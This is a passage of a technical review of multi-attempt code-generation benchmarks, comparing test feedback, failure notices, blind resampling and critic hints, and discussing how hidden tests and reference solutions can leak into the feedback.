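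| Rules already in the prompt, repeated | 61.1% |
| Advice for the observed failure, with the failed program to edit | 21.4% |

The advice helped, but matching it to the failure made no detectable difference. Most of the benefit seems to have come from general information about the task, which the first prompt could have included. Aphale and Singh tested this by putting the advice in the first prompt on 700 new scenes. First-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. After six attempts, the model had solved 92.4% of the scenes, compared with 89.6% when the advice came only after a failure and 73.1% with resampling. The new prompt also reworded the main instruction, so the advice may not account for all of the improvement. The general checklists in *PDEAgent-Bench*'s packets could be helping in the same way.

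General advice can also be wrong for a particular task. On a nut-insertion task, the robot had to grip the rim, but the advice said to grip the centre. The model recovered from 82.5% of failures with the advice and 97.5% without it.

The 21.4% for editing the failed program could come from severe anchoring, from the change in instruction (the model had to revise an old program instead of writing a new one), or from both. Aphale and Singh leave the cause open.

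Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, worked with stronger models and larger programs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Claude Sonnet model had four rounds to fix each of 55 real problems from SWE-bench Lite, a set of bug reports from open-source Python projects. In later rounds the agent received no information about its previous attempt, its previous patch, or the patch and a list of the target tests that still failed. (Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call the patch-only condition "blind". In the usual sense, the condition with no information is blind resampling.)

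Haiku solved 44% to 49% of the problems across the three conditions and Sonnet solved 85% to 89%, counting a problem as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed. Feedback had no detectable effect, but the experiment had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken seven to nine times as many problems. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues required every test to pass, the order of Haiku's three conditions reversed. The results are compatible with feedback helping a little, doing nothing or doing some harm.

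### What remains unknown about frontier models

The experiments with a proper placebo use models no larger than 7B, far below frontier models, and the penalty was already shrinking at that size. Verma expects it to disappear in models not much larger. Aphale and Singh also tried a 32B model on stacking, but it solved the same 52 of 55 failures with advice as with resampling, which left almost no room for a difference. GPT-5.2 did slightly better with resampling than with feedback on the interactive contest problems in *InteractBench*, though a single benchmark is weak evidence.

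Feedback may be worth more to a stronger model, because it can diagnose faults more accurately and its failed programs are probably closer to correct. Some stronger models gain even from a bare failure notice, as the next section describes. Repair may also be more useful on longer tasks. A ten-line function is easy to rewrite, but discarding a long equation solver because of one bad array index wastes a lot of working code. These arguments for repair are plausible, but a benchmark of frontier models would have to test them with its own controls.

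### The controls a multi-attempt benchmark needs

Comparing feedback with blind resampling shows whether it is a better use of the remaining attempts than asking again. Comparing it with a placebo shows whether the information in the packet matters, as opposed to the failed program, the layout or the extra text. A benchmark needs both comparisons because a placebo can do harm, and feedback that beats a harmful placebo may still be no better than resampling. In İşcan's June experiment, real test results beat the placebo by 26 cases to 11 but only tied with resampling. In an earlier run of the robot experiment, a placebo of generic instructions lowered recovery by almost 30 points compared with resampling.

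Feedback from another task makes a more realistic placebo. *RLEF* (2024) describes generating it by running an incorrect solution to a different problem and showing the model the resulting error messages. The loop still stops based on the real public tests, so only the message content is false. If the feedback packet contains general advice, a further condition should put that advice in the first prompt.

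All conditions should start from the same failed first attempts, as Verma's did. The comparison then depends only on the tasks that one condition solves and the other doesn't, which removes much of the noise. On *PDEAgent-Bench*, GPT-5.4 failed about 348 DOLFINx tasks on the first attempt, so a resampling condition with two retries would need at most 696 more programs. With feedback, the model solved about 26% of those tasks. If it solved 18% with resampling, and success under one condition were independent of success under the other, the experiment would have roughly a 70% chance of finding a significant difference. An experiment on a smaller benchmark would often miss a difference of that size.

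Resampling at temperature 0 cannot serve as the control because it returns much the same program each time. Verma found that retries were byte-for-byte identical, which would have kept the resampling score at the first-attempt rate. Any feedback packet could then beat that score just by changing the prompt.

Using temperature 0 only for the repairs, as Arimbur did, creates a different problem. Arimbur's prompt shows only the latest attempt, so a model that returns a program unchanged gets the same prompt again and stays stuck until its attempts run out. Resampling at 0.8 can't get stuck in this way, but it produces more programs to which the model assigns low probability. It is hard to say whether the mismatch favors repair or resampling. Verma avoided the mismatch by using temperature 0 only for the shared first attempt and 0.8 for every retry in all four conditions.

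## Experiments on how much error detail to return

The small models in Verma's study did not measurably improve when shown test output, and most of them did worse with a bare failure notice than with no feedback. Some stronger models improve a lot with either kind of message. The gain varies widely between models, and part of it may come from learning what the scoring tests require.

### A failure notice compared with the failed tests

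Yen and colleagues compared three ways of giving a model five attempts at a programming task. In the first, every attempt answers the original prompt. In the second, the prompt also includes all earlier programs, each with a notice that it failed the hidden tests. In the third, each failed program comes with up to two failed tests and their expected outputs.

The comparison used 45 tasks from MBPP Pro and 40 from HumanEval Pro. Each task requires a simple Python function and a harder one that builds on it. Each figure below averages three runs at temperature 0.7.

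| Model | Tasks | Independent attempts | Failure notice | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | MBPP Pro | 63.7% | 80.7% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | MBPP Pro | 52.6% | 62.2% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | MBPP Pro | 59.3% | 58.5% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | MBPP Pro | 45.2% | 48.1% | 67.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | HumanEval Pro | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | HumanEval Pro | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
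| DeepSeek V3.2 | HumanEval Pro | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | HumanEval Pro | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

The failure notice, which is close to Verma's placebo, raised Sonnet's scores by 17 points on MBPP Pro and 26 on HumanEval Pro, and Gemini's by 8 to 10 points, but changed the other two models' scores by at most 3.3 points. Yen and colleagues think Sonnet can work out for itself why its code failed. The notice also rules out the model's first reading of the task, which independent attempts may repeat.

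Compared with the failure notice, the failed tests raised all four models' scores by between 13 and 56 points. They also changed the ranking on HumanEval Pro, where Gemini came last with independent attempts and second with the failed tests. The gap between the best and worst model on that benchmark grew from 10.8 points with independent attempts to 29.2 with the failure notice and 51.7 with the failed tests. On MBPP Pro, the gap grew from 18.5 points with independent attempts to 31.1 with the failed tests, but the benchmark had so few tasks that the increase could be due to chance.

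Feedback can also narrow the gap between models. On AdvancedIF, a benchmark of complex instructions, the gap between seven models fell from 33.3 points to 6.7 after they received the grader's verdict on each requirement.

Someone choosing a model for work with feedback therefore needs to test it with feedback. Yen and colleagues simulated this choice by picking the best of the four coding models on ten HumanEval Pro tasks, then giving it five attempts at each of the other tasks, with failed tests as feedback. The model picked using independent attempts solved 70.8% of these tasks on average. The model picked using three attempts with feedback solved 96.8%, and the selection cost about a fifth less.

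Yen and colleagues caution that the feedback in this experiment came from the same tests that decided the score, and they did not run the final programs on a separate set of tests. The gains therefore combine finding bugs, learning unstated requirements and possibly fitting the programs to the examples. Sonnet rose from 35.8% to 97.5% on short functions, which makes it plausible that unstated requirements explain part of the gains. Yen and colleagues excluded tasks with missing function names but acknowledge that other defects may remain.

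*Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tests a repair tool called OpenCodeInterpreter on MBPP in two setups. When the first prompt included the tests, the first repair raised the share of solved tasks by an average of 4.6%. When the model saw test results only after a failure, the first repair raised it by 871.4%. Later repairs had similar effects in both setups. Most of the 871.4% gain probably came from the model seeing the full requirements for the first time.

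### What the models did with the messages

Part of the difference between the coding models comes from how often they resubmitted their previous program unchanged. Qwen3 Coder Flash did this in 48% of its revisions and DeepSeek V3.2 in 6%, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. An unchanged program will normally fail the same tests again, so Qwen wasted almost half of its extra attempts.

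One of the excluded tasks shows how this happens. The prompt described a function that checks several bank accounts for a negative balance, but mistakenly gave it the name of the simpler function, `below_zero`. The tests called `any_account_below_zero`, and the feedback showed that call. Sonnet renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen submitted the same program three times. In its fourth response it described the mismatch as a copy-paste error but kept the old name, and its fifth program was identical to the first.

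*Feedback That Backfires* tested remedies for repetition in models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Telling the model not to repeat a failed call did not reduce repetition. Replacing the call in the record with a generated description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. A code-repair prompt could likewise describe the fault without reprinting the program, but the model would then have no code to edit. It is unknown whether this would help a larger model such as Qwen3 Coder Flash.

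A model can also change the program without satisfying the requests in the feedback. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label 842 revisions from four benchmarks, two of them for coding. It judged that 22% of the revisions satisfied none of the requests, 34% satisfied some and 44% satisfied all. A second model agreed on the category for 80% of a sample. Many revisions that satisfied every request still failed because they broke something that had worked before, though this was less common in code than on tasks with long lists of requirements.

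### Grading criteria outside programming

One of those other benchmarks, CLBench DKR, tests reasoning about specialist material, and a grading model marks each answer against a list of criteria. Yen and colleagues used it to separate the effect of general advice from the effect of advice about what the grader is looking for. They had a critic model write feedback on each failed answer, either with or without access to the grading criteria. They then counted how many of the initially failed criteria the best later answer met.

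Models repaired 73.8% of the failed criteria when the critic knew the criteria and 36.8% when it did not. The second rate is about the same as with a bare failure notice (34.4%) or independent attempts with no feedback (36.5%), so plausible critiques added no measurable benefit unless the critic knew the criteria. Since independent attempts met more than a third of the failed criteria, a repair that follows feedback may not be due to the feedback.

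The informed critics worked from the list used for scoring. Their advantage shows that the models could act on the relevant information, but not that they could have found it themselves. Even with the list, passing the whole task was hard. In one case, GPT-5.2 reviewed a podcast package against 18 requirements. Over five attempts, the number of failed requirements fell from four to one, but the last revision fixed requirement 4 and broke requirement 11, so the task never passed.

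These tasks also depended more on the history in the prompt. Summarising earlier attempts lowered success by 6.1 points on DKR and 7.2 on research reports. It also hurt the medical benchmark, but not code. A possible reason is that a program gets a new test report after every change, whereas a model revising a long answer may need the earlier versions to see which parts were already right.

### Six messages about the same faulty program

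In *FeedbackEval*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five models the same faulty programs and changed only the feedback message. The 572 Python tasks come from HumanEval, CoderEval (functions in real projects) and SWE-bench Verified (real bug reports). For the first two sets, the researchers planted errors in correct programs or collected wrong answers from GPT-4o-mini.

The table gives the share of programs repaired in one try, averaged over GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4 and Qwen2.5.

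| Message | HumanEval | CoderEval | SWE-bench Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test output, static analysis, informed critique and failure notice together | 90.7% | 43.7% | 56.4% | 63.6% |
| Critique by a model that had seen the correct program | 89.0% | 41.1% | 58.4% | 62.9% |
| Test output | 85.9% | 40.4% | 47.6% | 57.9% |
| "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 79.6% | 36.1% | 43.5% | 53.1% |
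| Static analysis | 81.4% | 31.2% | 34.9% | 49.2% |
| Critique by a model that had not seen it | 72.1% | 30.9% | 43.4% | 48.8% |

On average, two of the detailed messages did worse than the bare notice. The static analysis came from pylint, which looks for style violations and possible bugs without running the program, so its report can be correct but have little to do with the failure. In one example, a function call had one argument too many. The test output showed the mismatch, and the model removed the extra argument. Pylint reported unused arguments, which led to a partial fix. The uninformed critic suggested several improvements, and the model added exception handling but did not fix the faulty call.

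Test output beat the bare notice by only 4.8 points, far less than in the Seq@K experiment. The models were older and had one repair attempt instead of four, and many of the programs contained a single planted error that a careful reader could find. As in the Seq@K experiment, the same tests produced the feedback and determined whether the repair succeeded, so some of this small advantage may come from the models seeing what the tests required.

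*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated the one-try experiment on HumanEval and CoderEval with two of the models. Test output again did best overall, with 60.4% against 57.5% for the bare notice with GPT-4o, and 66.6% against 62.5% with Claude 3.5. For GPT-4o, the advantage came entirely from CoderEval, as the bare notice did slightly better on HumanEval.

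The same study also tested 50 Java programs with planted logic errors. GPT-4o-mini repaired 43 with the bare notice and 41 with test output, a difference well within chance. The Java tests used a plain true-or-false assertion, which reports little beyond the failure itself, while Python's pytest usually prints the values it compared. "Test feedback" can therefore contain almost no information or nearly the whole answer, depending on the test framework. GPT-4o-mini had planted the errors itself, which may have made them unusually easy for it to find.

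Repair rates also depend on the kind of fault. Wrong results were the hardest faults for Arimbur's models to repair on HumanEval, but the models fixed about 63% of them on MBPP, where the tasks are shorter. *PROBE* (2026) likewise finds that models fix compilation errors more easily than faulty logic. Arimbur notes that the message after a wrong result contains little information about what the program got wrong. Sonnet and Gemini eventually solved 89% to 98% of the Seq@K tasks when shown the expected and actual values, so the low repair rate for wrong results may be partly due to the lack of detail in the message. The models and tasks differ too much to estimate how much of it is.

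Arimbur's error messages also came from the scoring tests. They revealed less than a list of expected outputs would, but a model could still learn from them which inputs or function names the tests used.

### Separate tests for feedback and scoring

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, kept feedback separate from scoring. They used 31 Python tasks in which careless code can create a vulnerability, such as letting a user read files outside a permitted folder. Each task has visible and hidden tests, and both sets check whether the program works correctly and resists attack.

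Liang and colleagues divided the tests into visible and hidden sets by type of behaviour, so a hidden test may use an encoding, a delimiter or a form of attack that no visible test covers. The model receives messages only about the visible tests, and the loop stops when they all pass or after two revisions. The hidden tests run once, on the final program.

Each feedback policy started from the same 465 initial programs, written by four Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One policy returned the full log of every visible failure, and another returned at most two failures in a fixed format, with security failures first. The third row below can be derived from the published counts because the loop never revises a program that already passes the visible tests.

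| Outcome | All failure logs | Two selected failures |
|---|---|---|
| First programs that failed a visible test | 252 | 252 |
| Revised programs that passed every visible test | 147 | 147 |
| Of those, programs that failed a hidden test | 37 | 38 |
| Programs that went from failing the hidden tests to passing | 83 | 80 |
| Programs that went from passing the hidden tests to failing | 3 | 0 |

The final verdicts under the two policies differed on only 12 of the 465 programs, with each policy doing better on six. On one of the three sets of tasks, a single randomly chosen log did as well as either policy. Once the model had one real failure to work on, more detail or better formatting made no detectable difference.

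The 80 or so repairs are better evidence of real improvement than the gains in the other experiments, because no message revealed a hidden test. But they don't show what the feedback contributed, since the comparison included neither blind resampling nor a bare notice. With only 31 tasks, none of the differences between the methods was statistically significant.

### When the visible tests pass and the program is still wrong

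A repair loop that uses only visible tests has no errors to return once a program passes them. In one condition, Liang and colleagues put the visible tests in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first prompt. All 55 of its programs for one set of tasks passed those tests, so none was sent back for revision, and allowing twenty attempts would not have changed any of them. Only 81.8% passed the hidden tests, which means that ten were wrong (the paper's text gives five).

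In another case, a program meant to accept only safe web addresses passed every visible check but failed hidden tests on addresses with deeply nested subdomains, embedded user names and encoded separators. The model could not have learned about these failures from the repair loop, whatever the message format.

Of the first programs that passed the visible tests, 12 of 213 (5.6%) failed a hidden one, compared with about a quarter of the programs that passed only after a revision. The difference may reflect fitting to the visible tests, but the tasks that needed a revision were probably harder to begin with. On İşcan's hard cases, such failures were more common under blind resampling than with feedback, so a high rate can occur without any feedback.

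Showing the model the visible tests before its first attempt had a similar drawback. It raised success on the hidden tests by an average of 19.3 points across nine combinations of model and benchmark, though it lowered success in two of them. But it also produced more programs that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. These made up 18.8% of the programs that passed the visible tests.

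An evaluator could respond by running the hidden tests after each attempt and returning only "failed". Sonnet's results suggest that a strong model could make good use of that message. But the hidden tests would then decide when the loop stops, which again risks false passes. Liang and colleagues instead recommend more varied visible tests, which expose failures for the model to repair while keeping the hidden tests out of the loop.

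### How many attempts are worth allowing

Arimbur allowed seven models up to four attempts to repair each failed program. The table, derived from Arimbur's published scores, shows the share of remaining failures fixed in each round, pooled across the models.

| Repair | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| First | 78 of 229 (34%) | 278 of 612 (45%) |
| Second | 21 of 151 (14%) | 64 of 334 (19%) |
| Third | 16 of 130 (12%) | 36 of 270 (13%) |
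| Fourth | 4 of 114 (4%) | 9 of 234 (4%) |

The first repair is clearly worth allowing. The second and third each fix a smaller but useful share, and the fourth fixes very little. Arimbur calculates that two repairs capture 76% to 95% of each model's total gain. The fourth repair might do better at a temperature above 0, where a model is less likely to get stuck.

Other experiments with short programs also found that the first few repairs give most of the gain. Kiecker and colleagues allowed ten repairs in five tools with three inexpensive models. Most of the gain came from the first three or four repairs, and it was close to zero after the fifth to seventh. On CoderEval, *FeedbackEval*'s models averaged 41.4%, 47.0% and 49.1% after one, two and three repairs with test output. With the bare notice, they went from 36.1% to 40.4%, so later repairs helped more when the models saw test output.

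Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, model the decline as exponential, with effectiveness after t repairs given by

E(t) = E₀ e^(−λt)

where E₀ is the share of tasks solved at the first attempt and λ is the rate of decline. For Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval, λ is 0.46, so effectiveness halves about every 1.5 repairs. They propose clearing the history and starting again once it has fallen by a chosen amount. The curve includes the effect of easy tasks dropping out, so it does not measure fatigue with the feedback alone. It also fits poorly for some models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet left too few failures to fit it at all. A fresh start needs some randomness, too. In *Feedback That Backfires*, deleting the failed attempt and retrying made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because the model saw the same prompt that had produced the failure.

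Harder or less familiar tasks can justify more attempts. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (2026) tests models on ABAP, a business-software language, and gives them compiler messages as feedback. No model solved more than 24.1% of the tasks at first, but GPT-5 reached 77.1% after five rounds. Opus 4.7, given critiques based on the grading criteria on DKR, went from 0% to 16.7%, 26.7%, 46.7% and 50.0% over five attempts, so its fourth attempt added more than its second. The benefit also depends on the model. *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026) gave models three rounds to make software packages build on a different type of processor. GPT-5-mini improved clearly, while DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained little.

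For short functions, this evidence supports three or four attempts in total. The model needs more attempts when the evaluator checks in stages. For example, an equation solver that crashes, then gives inaccurate results, then runs too slowly will pass only on its fourth attempt, one more than *PDEAgent-Bench* allows, even if the model fixes each fault as soon as the evaluator reports it.

When the messages come from the scoring tests, each extra attempt also leaks more of those tests to the model. With Yen and colleagues' messages, a model limited to three attempts sees at most four scoring tests, half the maximum for five attempts. Publishing the score after every attempt lets readers see how much of the result depended on the later messages.

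## Hints from a critic that has seen the answer

A critic, usually a second language model, reads the hidden tests or the reference solution and writes a hint, which can point out faults that the visible tests miss. The model under test sees only the hint.

A critic that has seen the answer is like a reviewer or client, who often knows what a program should do and can describe the problem without writing the code. Its hint can also supply a requirement missing from the task without revealing an expected output. For `busiest_hour`, "check what happens when hours tie" points to the repair but doesn't include the expected output, 9, so the hint gives the model nothing to hard-code.

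The main objection to these hints is that they can reveal the answer. Finding the fault is often the hard part of a repair, and a critic that has seen the answer can find it by comparing the program with a correct one. Yen and colleagues' critics measurably helped only when they had seen the grading criteria.

Free text also removes the protection that comes from having few possible messages. A 20-token hint from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10⁹⁴ messages. With 100 hidden tests, the counting argument then gives a margin above 1, which sets no limit.

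### How PAIR-Bench controls its hints

In *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback*, Le, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) try to control how much each hint reveals. Their benchmark, PAIR-Bench, contains 440 faulty Python programs that people submitted to the contest site Codeforces. Each problem has more than 100 tests, and each faulty program passes 10% to 55% of them. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, produced the reference solutions by repairing each program until it passed every test. The same model serves as the critic.

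The model under test first tries to repair the program without a hint. If any hidden test still fails, it gets up to ten turns, which work as follows:

1. The evaluator groups failing tests that seem related. Tests belong together if they run the same lines of the reference solution, have expected outputs of the same shape (a single value or a grid, for example) and fail in the same way. If this produces too many groups or very small ones, the evaluator uses looser criteria.
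2. It picks the group with the most failing tests and gives the critic a few of them.
3. The critic writes a hint at one of six levels.
4. The evaluator checks the hint and rejects it if it contains information reserved for a higher level, such as the location of the fault at level 2. The critic then tries again, up to a fixed limit.
5. The model revises its program, and the evaluator runs all the hidden tests.

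The first group starts at level 1. If the revision fixes the whole group, the next group starts one level lower, but never below level 1. If any test in the group still fails, the next hint is one level higher. After three turns on the same group, the evaluator moves to another. The first group therefore never receives a hint above level 3, and only a model that keeps failing reaches the most explicit hints.

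The table gives examples of the six levels. The third column paraphrases those that Le and colleagues give for a program that mishandles repeated values. The last column applies the same levels to the second attempt at `busiest_hour`, which returns the wrong hour when there is a tie.

| Level | What the hint may reveal | Program with repeated values | `busiest_hour` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The symptom | The output is too large, so something may be counted extra | The result is sometimes later than it should be |
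| 2 | The kind of input | It fails when the input has duplicates | It fails when two or more hours tie |
| 3 | What the program fails to track | It doesn't keep enough information about repeats | It doesn't track which tied hour is earliest |
| 4 | The likely location | The loop that updates the count | The line that calls `most_common` |
| 5 | The missing rule | One occurrence differs from several | The smallest tied hour is correct |
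| 6 | The direction of the repair | Add repeated values up instead of overwriting them | Find the highest count, then take the smallest hour that has it |

A level 2 hint would probably be enough for a model that reread the `busiest_hour` prompt, which states the tie rule. By level 6, the model only has to turn a sentence into code. None of the hints contains a test case, but the higher-level ones contain most of the diagnosis.

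The information the critic receives also depends on the hint level. For a level 2 hint, it receives features of the failing inputs and the mismatched outputs, but nothing that locates the fault. At level 4 it can also receive the relevant part of the program. Limiting the critic's information should make accidental leaks less likely. But the paper's overview lists the reference solution and the faulty program among the critic's inputs without mentioning any restriction by level, so it is unclear how strict these limits are. The paper also doesn't report how many hints the evaluator rejected.

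### What the hints added

Le and colleagues gave two of their eight models the same number of turns without hints. The table shows the share of programs that passed every hidden test.

| Model | First repair | Further turns without hints | Further turns with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 53.2% | 78.6% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 35.9% | 57.7% | 90.9% |

Gemini gained 42 points, about 25 from extra turns alone and the other 17 from the hints. Qwen gained 55 points, about 22 from extra turns alone and the other 33 from the hints.

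In the control, the models kept revising an existing program instead of resampling blindly. Anchoring on that program may have held them back, which would make the hints look more useful than they were. The experiment also didn't test hints that GPT-OSS 120B wrote without the reference solution. It might have found many of the bugs by itself, so the 17 and 33 points combine the effects of its programming skill and its access to the answer.

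The hidden tests also determine when the loop ends, and no separate tests check the final programs. False passes are probably less common than on HumanEval because each problem has more than 100 tests.

Hints narrowed the differences between models. On the first repair, the eight models ranged from 10.2% (Gemma 3 27B) to 65.7% (DeepSeek V3.2). With hints, the range was 72.0% to 99.3%.

Le and colleagues also let the critic write hints without an assigned group or level. Average final scores over three runs rose from 95.3% to 97.5% for Gemini and from 72.2% to 80.2% for Gemma. But the scores varied more from run to run, with an average standard deviation of 1.46 points instead of 0.24. Three runs are too few to estimate the variation precisely, although the pattern held for all eight models.

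### Repairs beyond the hinted failures

Le and colleagues conclude from PAIR-Bench that when a hint concerns one group of tests, most improvements stay within that group. After a revision, an average of 43% to 72% of the hinted group passed, depending on the model, compared with 7% to 11% of the previously failing tests outside it.

The two figures are not comparable because they have different denominators. The targeted figure divides by the size of the hinted group, and the broader figure divides by all the tests, including those that already passed. Suppose a program fails 40 of 100 tests and the hint concerns a group of 30 failures. A revision that fixes all 40 scores 100% on the targeted measure but 10% on the broader one, because only 10 of the fixed tests are outside the group. Choosing the largest group each time also leaves fewer failures outside it.

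Another of the paper's measures also points toward broad repair. It is the share of initially failing tests that the evaluator selected for a hint and the final program passed. DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest share, at about 20%, even though nearly all its final programs passed every test. If this measure covers only programs that needed hints, most of the failing tests started to pass without being selected. That would be unsurprising, since one bug can cause dozens of failures. Dividing the number of broader repairs by the number of failures outside the hinted group would give a clearer answer.

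### Nine combinations of feedback

*ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) varied written feedback and test output separately on 1,140 Python tasks, with up to ten rounds of feedback. Every model received compiler messages. Models were given output from all of the tests, only the first three or none. Written feedback was "expert", "novice" or absent, which makes nine combinations of test output and written feedback.

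GPT-4o wrote both the novice and the expert feedback. As the novice, it mostly restated the other messages in words, sometimes with a guess about the cause. As the expert, it compared the program with the reference solution. Each cell below gives the share of tasks GPT-4o solved, followed by the share the much smaller DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved.

| Written feedback | No test output | First three tests | All tests |
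|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% / 35.2% | 60.5% / 37.7% | 67.6% / 37.5% |
| Novice | 50.8% / 35.2% | 60.8% / 43.3% | 69.6% / 48.2% |
| Expert | 82.3% / 82.8% | 84.9% / 82.5% | 86.2% / 83.1% |

GPT-4o scored 30 points higher than the smaller DeepSeek-Coder when the models saw full test output but no written feedback. With expert hints and no test output, DeepSeek-Coder did slightly better than GPT-4o. It could fix a bug that someone else had diagnosed, but it gained almost nothing from raw test output. A benchmark that used only expert hints would not have shown this difference.

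The top-left cell is almost the same as a single attempt. Nearly all the programs compiled, so there was little compiler feedback, and the models ran at temperature 0. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the expert gain ordinary resampling would have produced.

Giving a model more information sometimes lowered its success rate. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat solved 75.9% of the tasks with expert hints alone, but only 57.1% when the prompt also included all the test output. Han and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to use complex feedback.

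### Searching a hint for the answer

Han and colleagues told the expert critic not to reveal the reference solution or mention having seen it. They then searched the hints for "ground truth code", the prompt's name for the reference solution. The term appeared in 2.5% of GPT-4o's hints, 31.4% of GPT-4 Turbo's and 51.1% of GPT-4's.

They also compared one round of expert hints from GPT-4o with one round in which the model saw the reference code itself.

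| Model under test | No feedback | Expert hint | Reference code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.0% | 70.0% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o | 50.8% | 68.5% | 79.7% |

The gap between the last two columns is good evidence that the hints usually didn't copy the answer. But a single hint still gave GPT-4 about 46% of the gain it got from seeing the reference code, and GPT-4o about 61%. GPT-4o also failed a fifth of the tasks with the correct code in its prompt, so even with hints that revealed the whole answer, it would have scored well below 100%.

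Searching for a telltale phrase finds critics that mention their source, but it doesn't measure how much of the solution they disclose. In one hint that the paper presents as clean, the critic points out a wrong call to `shutil.make_archive`, a Python function that creates archives, and then writes out the corrected call with all three arguments, which the model can paste into the program. In an example of a leak, the critic tells the model to rename a class to match the reference, but that name could simply be a requirement missing from the task.

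The leak rate doesn't predict how useful the hints are either. GPT-4o's hints rarely contained the phrase, yet they helped all three tested models more than GPT-4's hints did. This suggests that mentioning the reference did not make the hints work, but it doesn't show how much of the solution the hints contained.

### Five levels of help with research code

In *RECODE-H*, Miao, Zou and colleagues (2026) searched for the reference code itself. Their benchmark has 102 tasks in which a model implements a method from a published paper inside the paper's code repository. The critic, OpenAI's o4-mini, sees the test results and an annotated copy of the original code. The table gives the share of tasks solved within ten rounds.

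| Level | Feedback | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Failure notice and execution log | 29.4% | 10.8% | 14.7% |
| 1 | Also a short description of the error | 45.1% | 26.5% | 24.5% |
| 2 | Also an explanation of the cause | 55.9% | 43.1% | 33.3% |
| 3 | Also instructions for the repair, in words | 63.7% | 49.0% | 33.3% |
| 4 | Also the relevant reference code | 71.6% | 70.6% | 48.0% |

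Miao and colleagues checked a sample of 1,000 hints for reference code. At levels 1 to 3, at most 2% of the hints from any of the four critics contained it, and none of o4-mini's did.

But the same search found reference code in only 19.5% of o4-mini's level 4 hints, which should all contain it. Either the critic usually left the code out or the search missed most of it. If the search missed it, the low rates at the other levels are weak evidence that those hints don't contain reference code.

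A hint can also be nearly as useful as the code without copying any of it. With 15 rounds, GPT-5 solved 96.3% of the tasks when given level 3 instructions and 97.2% when given the reference code. At level 0, increasing the limit from 10 to 15 rounds raised its score from 29.4% to 54.9%, about what it had achieved in 10 rounds with explanations of the cause. Comparisons of hint levels therefore mean little unless the number of rounds is the same.

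A language model judge might catch paraphrased answers that a text search misses. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) uses a judge that reads the solution, the student model's answer and the critic's message. The check covered mathematics and linguistic puzzles, so how well it would work for code is uncertain. In that paper, critics without access to the answer had the lowest leak rates. Withholding the reference solution doesn't rule out a leak, though, because a capable critic can solve the task itself and give the answer away.

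### Changed rankings

On *RECODE-H*, DeepSeek-V3.1 was behind Claude Sonnet 4 at level 0 but nearly matched GPT-5 at level 4. One reason may be that models differ in how often they act on hints. Miao and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the revisions. By its classification, GPT-5 itself adopted about 92% of the feedback at level 4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro adopted about 59%. Errors almost never disappeared unless the model had adopted the feedback about them.

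*When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues, 2025) found changes in the rankings of ten models on three sets of coding tasks. The models got a short summary of each task, while a simulated user, played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got the full description and a correct solution. The user was told not to leak the exact solution. Over up to five rounds, it replied with a sentence, a paragraph, suggested code changes or a new version of the question.

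On the LiveCodeBench tasks, some models moved four places in the ranking compared with a single attempt at the full description. Suggested code changes also narrowed the gap between models. The average share of tests passed ranged from 34.7% to 96.1% in the single attempt, and from 48.3% to 75.6% with code suggestions. Gemma 7B, the weakest model in the single attempt, rose to 52.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 93.7% to 73.5%.

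The changes reflect more than skill at using feedback. Strong models lost task details that they could have used immediately, while weak models received code from a user that had seen a solution. With only 70 LiveCodeBench tasks, some of the changes could also be noise.

As a control, Pan and colleagues had the models criticise their own programs for five rounds using only the shortened description. On tasks from APPS, the resulting programs passed 3.4% of the tests on average, compared with 42.8% when the user suggested code changes. Most of that difference probably came from information about the task, since a single attempt with the full description scored 33.5%.

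### What a score with hints measures

A score obtained with informed hints depends on both the model and the critic. Le and colleagues showed the critic's effect by switching the critic from GPT-OSS 120B to DeepSeek V3.2 for three models.

| Model under test | GPT-OSS 120B as critic | DeepSeek V3.2 as critic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 95.5% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.9% | 75.0% |
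| Mistral Small 3.2 | 79.8% | 67.5% |

The ranking stayed the same, but the gap between Gemini and Mistral grew from 16 points to 25. GPT-OSS 120B may have had an advantage because it had written the reference solutions. Scores from benchmarks with different critics are therefore not comparable, and when models are close, even their ranking on a single benchmark may depend on the critic.

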